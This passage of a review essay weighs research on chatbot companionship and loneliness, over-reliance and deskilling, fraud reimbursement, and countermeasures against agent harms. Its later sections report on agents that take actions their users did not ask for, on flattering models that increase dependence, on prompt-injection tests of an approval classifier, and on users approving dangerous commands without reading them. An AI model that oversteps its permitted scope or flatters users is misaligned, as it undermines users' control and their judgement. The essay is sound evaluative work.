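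None of the assigned conditions had a statistically significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The New York Times reported this second finding, which is only a correlation.

Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. The lack of an effect from the assigned conditions therefore does not show that ChatGPT is harmless either.

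The assigned topics may also have changed the conversations less than their labels suggest. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a four-week ChatGPT trial with the same combination of topics and voices, possibly with the same participants. In the personal group, 43.1% of conversations were about emotional support, compared with 9.6% in the open-ended group. The personal group's other conversations would dilute any effect of emotional talk.

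That paper concludes that emotional support from AI was better only for people who had chosen it. People who seek support from a chatbot may differ from those who are told to, so selection may partly explain this result. The paper also concludes that the AI support changed people's preferences between AI and human help even when they had not chosen it, which is harder to explain by selection.

### Warmer and colder models

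AISI and the University of Oxford randomised how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers altered it with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its output in a chosen direction. A multiplier, λ, controls the strength. At λ = +1 the model made jokes, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user's life. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was unchanged.

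The main trial had 2,028 participants, the same UK adults whose survey answers AISI used for its figures on companionship. Each talked to one of five versions of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats. About 89% of participants finished, which is high for a month of daily tasks.

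On a 100-point scale, people rated the warmer versions (λ above 0) as 7.4 points more engaging than the colder ones (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 9.5). They did not rate the warmer versions as more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points, with an interval of −1.9 to 2.3). The difference in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Each week participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and those with warmer models scored 6.0 points higher. Sadness increased in every group, but faster with warmer models. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. People given warmer models also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues see this as an early sign of "wanting" diverging from "liking", as in addiction, where people crave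 something they enjoy less and less.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that attachment also grows as excitement fades in many happy marriages, but they argue that a healthy relationship becomes more rewarding in other ways as it deepens. In their trial, people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week across all groups, and faster with warmer models.

This is good evidence that a developer's design choices affect attachment, but the effect is small. Six points of sadness on a 100-point scale is far less than the distress that defines emotional dependence. The comparison is also with deliberately cold models, which few companies sell. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they became steadily warmer over that period. The median 2025 release was about as warm as their model at λ = 0.28. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth and then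 declined, so commercial chatbots may already be near the level of warmth that produces the most attachment.

The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's warmth did. People assigned to personal topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance (6.4 to 10.9), whereas warmth added 2.7 points. But the reliance measure covers wanting to discuss one's problems with the AI and acting on its advice. People who spent a month debating UK policy had little advice to act on, so part of the 8.6-point difference probably comes from how reliance was measured.

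Kirk and colleagues recruited another 1,506 people from the same pool, who talked to a model once and answered questions a month later. The researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health from four weeks of regular use.

### Can a chatbot relieve loneliness?

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic bot reduced people's loneliness significantly, and by about as much as talking to another person did. A helpful bot without the empathy produced a small decrease, and a bot told to be useless produced none. These differences make it unlikely that people felt better merely because time had passed or they had something to do.

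In a further experiment, people talked to the empathetic bot every day for a week and again reported less loneliness. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas and colleagues limit their claim to momentary feelings of loneliness over a day and a week. These feelings can improve without a person having any more friends a month later.

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a two-week trial with 296 first-year university students. Researchers randomly assigned each student to text another first-year student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

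The journal group provides a needed comparison, because people in a study of loneliness may feel better simply from paying attention to their day. Without that group, a fall in loneliness among chatbot users could have looked like an effect of the chatbot. However, new students are unusually open to making friends, and a stranger of the same age who has just arrived on the same campus is a better potential friend than most lonely people have available.

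In the largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The assigned conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and led them to eat dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the number of participants as 12,365 and reports that the AI group also spent less time with friends and family.

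Measuring dinners and time with friends partly answers the objection that loneliness is only a feeling people report, although participants reported these measures themselves too. The study's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), includes the plan to measure real-life contact, so the team did not choose these outcomes after seeing bad results.

Two things call for caution. In a trial this large, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant, so significance is a poor guide to how much lonelier anyone became. Also, the control group had no daily task, and people who have to describe their personal lives every day for a month may brood on their problems, whether they do so to an AI or in a diary. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might in some cases "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". A journal group like the one in the student trial would have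 shown how much of the harm came from the AI.

Participants in the French trial nevertheless rated their AI conversations as pleasant. In the records from Claude, users likewise gave a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgement.

### Taking the chatbot away

Most people don't use AI for companionship, so trials that assign people to have personal conversations with it may reveal little about ordinary use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Only 3.2% of the participants' earlier conversations had been about relationships or personal reflection.

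This trial comes closest to randomising the amount of use. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with one day without it. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the effect could be close to zero. An effect of 0.10 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw others in person more often (0.18 standard deviations). Their mood, wider well-being and working hours did not measurably change.

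Zhao and colleagues suggest that people use AI for small favours they would otherwise ask of each other. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe, for example, may ring her mother. In the 14-day group, about 8% of written answers described turning to people for help that participants would otherwise have sought from AI, and 19% described seeking more contact generally. Another 42% reported little or no change in participants' social lives.

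The participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected to feel better for giving up AI. Zhao and colleagues had the control group abstain for one day to reduce this problem. They could not remove it, because a person who gives something up for two weeks has more reason to look for a benefit than one who gives it up for a day.

The control group also had more dropouts, with only 74% completing the final survey compared with about 86% of the 14-day group. If contented people in the control group were the most likely to lose interest, those who remained would be lonelier, and giving up AI would look more beneficial than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting the results to account for dropouts, but reweighting corrects only for differences they had measured. In the other direction, about 19% of those who finished in the 14-day group had broken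 their abstinence, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. This is surprising, because ChatGPT's usage data showed no significant difference between the groups by then. The 14-day group may have kept the habit of asking other people for help. But only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey, so dropout is a more serious concern for this result than for the main one.

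Heavy users gained no more from stopping than light users. If heavy use caused the poor outcomes that Fang and colleagues observed, one would expect heavy users to gain the most. This result is evidence against the simplest causal explanation of their correlation, though participants may have estimated their own daily use inaccurately. People who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer did gain more, but account age was not randomised, and early adopters may differ from other users in many ways.

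| Study | What the researchers assigned | Comparison | Length | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | A chat with an empathetic bot | Less empathetic bots, or a person | 15 minutes | Lower than with other bots |
| UBC News | Daily chats with a supportive bot | A daily journal entry | 2 weeks | No difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Topic and voice | Other topics and voices | 4 weeks | No significant difference |
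| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversations with AI | Usual behaviour | 4 weeks | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI | 1 day without AI | 2 weeks | Lower without AI |

These results are compatible if a chatbot lifts people's mood while they talk to it but, over several weeks, replaces some human contact, such as phone calls to friends. The pattern could also arise simply because the shortest experiments measured feelings immediately after a pleasant activity.

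### Effects over a year

No trial in the table assigned people to a condition for more than four weeks, and only correlational studies have followed people for much longer. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, the order reversed, and people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

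In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship with its chatbots predicted lower well-being. They link this to less contact with other people. But they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell after people began relying on the chatbot. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, only 439 completed the second. If people whose lives had improved lost interest in both the app and the survey, the results would make companionship look worse than it is.

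### Habit and rare cases

The evidence that ordinary volunteers become dependent on chatbots, a separate outcome from loneliness, is weak. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games. Participants did their assigned activity every day for three weeks and later reported whether they had continued. Of the 65 people who answered in each group, 40 (62%) had continued with the word games but only 14 (22%) with the chatbot, a difference of 40 percentage points (95% interval about 25 to 55).

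That is strong evidence that the chatbot was less habit-forming than word games for the average participant, but very weak evidence about the few people who might become dependent. If they make up 0.15% of users, which is OpenAI's estimate for heightened emotional attachment among ChatGPT's weekly users, a group of 65 would have about a 9% chance of including at least one. A trial with 981 people would include one or two, and Kirk and colleagues' main trial about three. So few people's scores would have almost no effect on an average.

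Recruitment probably reduces the number further. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who depends heavily on a chatbot would probably refuse. Researchers who assign people to a potentially harmful chatbot must also monitor them, as Kirk and colleagues did, and may stop a crisis that would have continued outside the study.

A larger trial could analyse vulnerable people separately. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, note that an average can hide harm to one group, citing research in which social media use was associated with better moods in some adolescents and worse in others. They also warn that subgroup analyses easily produce false findings. A researcher who tests 20 unaffected groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect one to show an effect by chance.

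The trials have a comparison group, but the average changes they measure are small. Usage records include people in serious difficulty, though without a comparison group it is hard to tell how far AI use contributed. The findings are most consistent on separation from the AI. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial became sadder as the end of the trial approached, and Character.AI users posted about withdrawal when the service failed.

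### Two errors in taking advice

People who get advice from an AI can err by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. Ibrahim and colleagues trace this distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called the two errors "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. People may reject good advice because they overrate their own ability or once saw the system make a mistake.

Researchers can measure both errors by asking a person to answer a question, showing the AI's answer and letting the person answer again. The informative cases are those in which exactly one of the two was right at first:

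over-reliance rate = switches to the AI's wrong answer ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

under-reliance rate = refusals to switch ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

Suppose a person answers some questions and can change her answers after seeing an AI's. On 20 questions she is right at first and the AI is wrong, and she switches to the AI's answer on 12, so her over-reliance rate is 60%. On another 40 she is wrong at first and the AI is right, and she keeps her own answer on 10, so her under-reliance rate is 25%. A stern warning about AI errors might cut her over-reliance rate to 20% and raise her under-reliance rate to 60%. She would then get 8 more questions right in the first group and 14 more wrong in the second, but researchers who measured only over-reliance would count the warning as a success.

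This design works for questions with a known correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output is often partly right, and that decisions about relationships or careers have no agreed answer. The design also makes people think before they see the AI's answer, which many users never do, so these rates may well understate over-reliance in everyday use.

### Following a better adviser

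Counting errors is not enough to tell whether reliance is harmful. The table shows the results on 100 yes-or-no questions for a person who is right on 80% and an AI that is right on 90%, if their mistakes are unrelated.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If the person always follows the AI, she accepts all 10 of its errors, so her over-reliance rate is 100%. But she also gets 90 questions right instead of the 80 she would get right alone. Following the AI corrects 18 of her mistakes and introduces 8 new ones.

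She would do better still if she could tell when to overrule it. If she accepts a share a of the AI's correct answers when they disagree, and rejects a share r of its wrong ones, her accuracy is:

accuracy = 72% + 18% × a + 8% × r

With perfect discrimination (a = 1, r = 1) she would reach 98%. If she instead becomes more sceptical, catching half of the AI's errors but rejecting 30% of its good advice, her accuracy is 72% + 12.6% + 4%, or 88.6%, which is worse than following it blindly. When she catches half the errors, she does better than blind reliance only if she rejects less than about 22% of the good advice.

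Whether she over-relies depends on whether we judge before or after the answers are known. In hindsight, she over-relied on the 8 questions where her own judgement would have served her better. Before she knew the answers, always following the AI was her best policy unless she had some way to identify those 8. Reliance is better judged against the other policies available at the time, and it seems wrong to call hers harmful merely because someone with the answer key can see the errors.

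One such policy is to check. When lawyers filed a brief with six court cases that a language model had invented, the alternative to trusting the model was to look the cases up, which takes minutes. It wouldn't have helped the lawyers' defence that the model knew more case law than they did. A check is worth making if:

chance of error × chance the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

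If an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and a check catches 80% of errors, checking saves $40 on average when a mistake costs $500, and $4 when it costs $50. A check that takes $10 worth of time is therefore worthwhile only in the first case. This is why accepting answers without checking them can be sensible for a restaurant booking but reckless for a dose of medicine.

The simple count also gives every error equal weight. In the example, always following the AI prevents 18 errors and introduces 8. If each new error does more than 2.25 times as much damage as each one prevented, the person is worse off despite being right more often. This could happen if she tends to make cautious mistakes, such as ordering an unnecessary scan, while the AI occasionally misses a tumour.

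Relying on an AI system can be reasonable for each person and still create a collective risk. A hundred clerks working alone make different mistakes on different days. If they all follow the same system, they will make the same mistake at once, and none of them will be in a position to notice. They might make fewer errors in total but far more on the worst day. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this concern about hospitals and public services that adopt the same models.

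For personal decisions, there may be no accuracy rate to compare. When a user asks an AI whether to leave his wife, for example, the right answer depends partly on what he values. Li and colleagues argue that a change in a user is not harmful in itself, since people seek advice in order to change their minds, and that anyone who claims harm has to name the bad outcome. For this user, the bad outcome might be acting on values he later recognises as not his own.

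### Losing skills and not acquiring them

Even when relying on an AI improves a person's decisions, it may weaken her ability to make them without it. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and after years of following it, her own accuracy drops from 80% to 70%. This loss affects her decisions only when the AI is unavailable, because otherwise she follows its advice. Overall, she is still right more often than if she had never used AI, as long as the AI is available more than half the time.

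That calculation leaves out the value of being able to notice when the AI is wrong. It also assumes that she already had the skill, which a student or a new employee does not.

In Anthropic's trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had programmers learn a Python library that was new to them and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored lower, and they had not completed the work significantly faster.

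The programmers were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, so this is good evidence that AI help can impair learning. Within the AI group, those who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who had the assistant write the code. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions.

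The trial covered a single session with a quiz soon afterwards, whereas professional programmers return to a library for months. Over that time, some of those who scored badly might catch up by having to fix their own mistakes, but others might ask the AI to fix them. The result also concerns failure to learn a new skill rather than loss of an existing one.

The best-known evidence on losing an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the software, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in a smaller share of patients after its introduction than before.

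Doctors who grow used to a highlighted screen may well search less carefully without one, but the comparison between the two periods was not randomised. If the later patients were healthier or the clinics had become busier, the detection rate could have fallen without any loss of skill. Including clinics that never introduced the software would have helped, because a similar fall there would point to some other cause. The study also can't show whether the doctors would recover their old detection rate after a few weeks without the software.

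Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people who wrote with a language model produced less varied ideas and more similar phrasing, even after the researchers took the model away. Less variety across a group doesn't necessarily mean that each writer lost skill, because a person's prose may have improved as it became more like everyone else's.

Usage records add little evidence about skill because they show what people do with AI, not what they could do without it. Experts may have good reason to delegate as much as they do in Anthropic's logs, but beginners who delegate as much may fail to learn the subject. Programmers in Anthropic's trial learned less when they had AI help.

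## Trials of countermeasures

Researchers have tested countermeasures much less thoroughly than they have measured the harms. The best evidence is on the UK's rule that payment firms must reimburse fraud victims, and on prompts that ask people to approve an agent's actions. Most measures against emotional dependence have no published outcome data.

### Payment warnings and delays

A bank can warn a customer about a suspicious payment or hold the money while it investigates. NAB, one of Australia's largest banks, introduced payment alerts in March 2023, and by July 2024 its customers had abandoned more than A$100 million in payments linked to potential scams. The alerts may have saved less than that, because some of the payments were probably legitimate and some customers may have paid later or through another bank. Customers' losses also fell by about 17% in the six months to March 2024 compared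 with a year earlier, while scam reports rose by about 10%. But NAB had made other changes over those years, such as removing links from its text messages, so the alerts may have caused only part of the fall.

Some people also click past warnings out of habit. In a survey reported by Finextra, only 33% of UK adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. A company that sells fraud prevention commissioned the survey, so it had an interest in finding that existing warnings fail.

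Unlike NAB's figures, a randomised trial would include a control group, so it could show whether better wording helps. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* is a registered plan to divide 3,000 people equally between a control group and three types of tip or warning.

A hold on a payment takes effect even if the customer ignores every warning. Since 30 October 2024, UK payment firms have been able to delay a transfer by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, according to the FCA, the country's financial regulator. A delay should help most when the fraud depends on urgency, as when a caller uses a cloned voice to ask for bail money. It may do little for someone who has trusted the fraudster for months. There seem to be no published figures on how much fraud these delays have stopped, and their effect will be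 hard to isolate because compulsory reimbursement of victims began only three weeks earlier.

### Compulsory reimbursement in the UK

Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer. The victim's firm and the firm that received the money each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. Before then, the receiving firm usually paid nothing. The rule applies whether or not the criminal used AI.

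A firm can refuse to reimburse a customer who ignored warnings or was otherwise careless enough, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected the case. It can also deduct up to £100 from a reimbursement. The rule excludes international transfers and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which are common routes in investment fraud.

The UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned an evaluation of the rule's first year, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Monthly losses were about 21% lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million transferred fell even more, from £181 to £116, so a decline in payments can't explain the drop.

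This seems to contradict UK Finance's report that losses from such fraud rose in 2025, but the two sources date cases differently. UK Finance dates a case by when the firm closes the claim, and Frontier Economics by when the victim paid. Victims of investment fraud may take 18 months on average to report it, so many of the claims closed in 2025 probably concerned payments from before the rule. When Frontier Economics grouped its data by claim date and left out investment fraud, the two sources broadly agreed.

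For the same reason, the evaluation can't show how investment fraud changed. Many victims who paid during the rule's first year had not yet reported the fraud when Frontier Economics collected its data in December 2025. The 21% fall therefore provides little evidence about romance-baiting, the type of fraud in which AI seems able to replace the most labour.

The rule's contribution to the fall is also hard to estimate, because it applied to every firm at once and left no control group. Frontier Economics relies partly on differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their transfers cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. This fits the theory that the rule caused the fall, since firms with more fraud had more to lose. But firms with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway.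 Many firms also told Frontier Economics that the rule had prompted or accelerated their new controls.

Frontier Economics calls the rule a key driver of the fall but does not estimate how much of the fall it caused. In its announcement of the findings, the regulator attributes the entire £73 million to the rule.

The total that firms paid to victims did not change, because they reimbursed a larger share of smaller losses. Their other costs, such as fraud detection and claims handling, rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year. If the rule caused the whole fall, its net benefit was:

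£73 million − (£44 million to £56 million) = £17 million to £29 million a year

Criminals may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, and also prevented £18 million in losses that victims have yet to report, its net effect would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still expects a gain, because it thinks fraud would otherwise have grown, partly through criminals' use of AI. That is plausible, but the conclusion then depends on how much fraud would have grown, which nobody has measured. The calculation also omits the distress that victims avoided.

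Payouts still depend heavily on the firm. Across all cases, the share of losses that firms reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%, but individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they record cases differently. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a higher share, 88% over the first 18 months, because it leaves out claims that fall outside the rule.

Frontier Economics found no evidence for critics' prediction that people would take less care if they expected a refund. However, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025, so people could still become less careful as awareness grows.

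### Filters for fraudulent conversations

AI developers can scan conversations for signs of fraud. Gressel and colleagues tested three popular content filters on romance-baiting conversations written by an AI model. Each conversation covered a week of contact and trust-building but stopped before any request to invest. For comparison, they also ran the filters on conversations from two other scams and on ordinary chats, with 250 conversations of each type. The table gives the share of conversations in which a filter flagged at least one message.

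| Type of conversation | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online sales scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the filters correctly identified the romance-baiting. Every flag was for something else. For example, OpenAI's filter flagged an affectionate joke about awkwardness as harassment. OpenAI's and Google's filters screen mainly for abusive language, so their failure is unsurprising. Llama Guard does screen for crime, and it caught most scams that involved threats or suspicious payments, but romance-baiting contains neither at this stage.

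OpenAI's filter flagged romance-baiting far more often than ordinary chat, but probably because of the flirtation rather than the fraud. The test included no genuine courtships, which the filter might also flag. If a developer blocked every flagged conversation, most of those blocked might be between genuine couples.

Gressel and colleagues propose, but did not test, software that monitors a whole relationship for a pattern such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. The software could act too late, because human staff usually take over from the trust-builders before the victim invests, and an AI developer would not see that part of the conversation.

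### Approval without reading

Developers commonly try to prevent unauthorised actions by requiring agents to ask for permission before acting. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

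The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The fall over time is harder to attribute to these conditions, and it suggests that each unnecessary request makes the necessary ones less effective.

Anthropic ran the study in support of "auto mode", in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic does not report how often it wrongly blocked safe commands in this experiment, so the comparison omits the main drawback of a strict filter. The company also benefits commercially if customers interrupt its agent less. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its usage data give some hope that such reviews can work. Users reject 39% of the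 plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they may pay more attention when deciding about the whole task.

An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested auto mode against prompt injection. With auto mode on, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Without it, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or less than one expected success in 720 attempts, so the test could barely measure what auto mode added.

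The best evidence about people who don't write software comes from Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

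One group had to approve every action. In the second, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Design | Requests per person | Excess actions approved when asked | Excess actions blocked | Time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approves everything | 18.0 | 40% | 60% | 142 seconds |
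| Model refers some actions | 10.0 | 46% | 54% | 120 seconds |
| User sets rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% | 129 seconds |

Setting rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes when asked. The rules group felt no less in control than the other groups. Yan assigned later recruits only to the rules group, so the comparison is not fully randomised, but the 20-percentage-point gap between that group and the group that approved everything is large.

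In the second group's design, the model referred all seven excess actions to the user, and users approved almost half of them. Even a perfect detector therefore gives limited protection if users can override its warnings.

Not every approval was a mistake. Of the people who had to approve everything, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. An action is no longer unauthorised once the user has agreed to a plain description of it. The 40% is therefore the share of extra actions that people accepted, and some people may have been glad to accept them.

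People in Yan's study refused far more often than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions instead of computer commands, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, so they had reason to stay alert. In real use, harmful requests are rare and often hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any code.

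### Less access and fewer irreversible actions

Limiting an agent's access can prevent harm even when the user isn't paying attention, because an agent that can't reach a live database can't delete it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, running an agent in an isolated environment is safe but takes a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. No published trials seem to compare real losses under narrow and broad access.

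Access limits also do not prevent some unwanted behaviour. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but did more than the task required. An agent with permission to edit a folder can rewrite every file in it when the user wanted one correction.

Even a simple limit can be hard to enforce. Yan tested software that applied rules such as "never delete" by having a language model read each tool's description. It failed to block 14% of the forbidden tools and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so error rates on typical tools may be lower.

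One compromise is to ask for confirmation only before irreversible actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, recommends matching permissions to risk in this way but does not measure the effect on harm. Anthropic's experiment suggests that fewer requests would help only partly, since testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Confirmations might work better if they described the consequence, such as "this permanently deletes 4,000 emails", instead of the command.

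The same study recommends checkpoints that let users undo what an agent has done. These protect people who approve an agent's actions without reading them, but they can't recall a sent email or a payment to a criminal. Users also have to notice the damage before they can undo it, and only 20% of the developers in the study logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

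When an agent harms a stranger, the victim may not know whose agent it is. Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 break-in a week before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents. Chocron and colleagues propose a faster way to make such links, which would work only if the agent runs on a model hosted by a company that keeps logs.

An authorised investigator, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, places a distinctive marker where the agent will read it. If the operator is careless but honest, a made-up reference number in a reply to the agent is enough. The agent passes the text to its model, so the number ends up in the hosting company's logs. The investigator then gives the company the number and a narrow time window, which the company uses to find the account.

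A criminal could remove the number by having other software rewrite incoming text before the model receives it. Against such criminals, the investigator uses several features of the content that the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Removing these features would also make the agent worse at that task.

Each of these features also occurs in innocent conversations, so the company looks for several together. Suppose each appears by chance in one session in 100, independently of the others, and the time window contains 100,000 sessions. One feature would match about 1,000 innocent sessions, but three together would match 0.1 on average.

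Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection of simple markers and good results against operators who tried to evade the method. They tested it in their own experiments with communication, web and hacking agents, and do not report using it to catch an unknown operator. The method can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model privately. It also works only if the agent reads something new, so it is little use to a victim who discovers the damage after the agent has finished.

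The method also reduces customers' privacy, because a company has to search their conversations at someone else's request. Chocron and colleagues propose that companies accept requests only from authenticated investigators and keep a record for audit. Even then, the company identifies only an account, which a criminal may have opened with a stolen identity.

### Making users think first

Several experiments have tried to reduce over-reliance by changing how an AI presents its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people either decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer, wait for the answer, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably reject them.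 People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested other measures, such as a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words. They reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) had a more encouraging result. People answered medical questions with help from an AI, and when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, they agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. All three studies used tasks with known answers, so the results may not carry over to personal decisions.

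### Less flattery and more breaks

Developers can train models not to flatter users or encourage unhealthy attachment. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. These figures measure the model's responses and do not show whether any user became less dependent.

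There is better evidence that flattery affects people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people talk to AI models about personal conflicts. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Removing flattery may therefore improve users' judgement while making them like the product less. Kirk and colleagues' trial points to a similar trade-off, since people became less attached to colder models but found them less engaging.

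OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT in August 2025, but there seem to be no published data on whether they reduce use or dependence. A company could test this cheaply by showing reminders to a random half of its users. The trial would need to measure more than session length, since someone who closes the app at a reminder and reopens it ten minutes later has not become less dependent.

### Laws on companion chatbots

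New laws could act as natural experiments, because they change what companies do on a known date. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires similar reminders, along with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, and an earlier draft would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

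No outcome data seem to exist for any of these laws. Researchers could estimate the effect of a state law by comparing trends:

effect = change in the state with the law − change in states without it

Suppose the share of teenagers who use a companion chatbot every day falls from 12% to 9% in California and from 12% to 10% in states without such a law. The estimated effect would be a fall of one percentage point, because two of California's three points would probably have happened anyway. (These figures are invented.)

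This comparison fails if companies show the same reminders everywhere because it is simpler. Use would then fall equally in both groups of states, and a successful law would appear to have had no effect. China's rules apply to the whole country at once, so researchers there would have to compare users with their own past behaviour or with users of services the rules don't cover.

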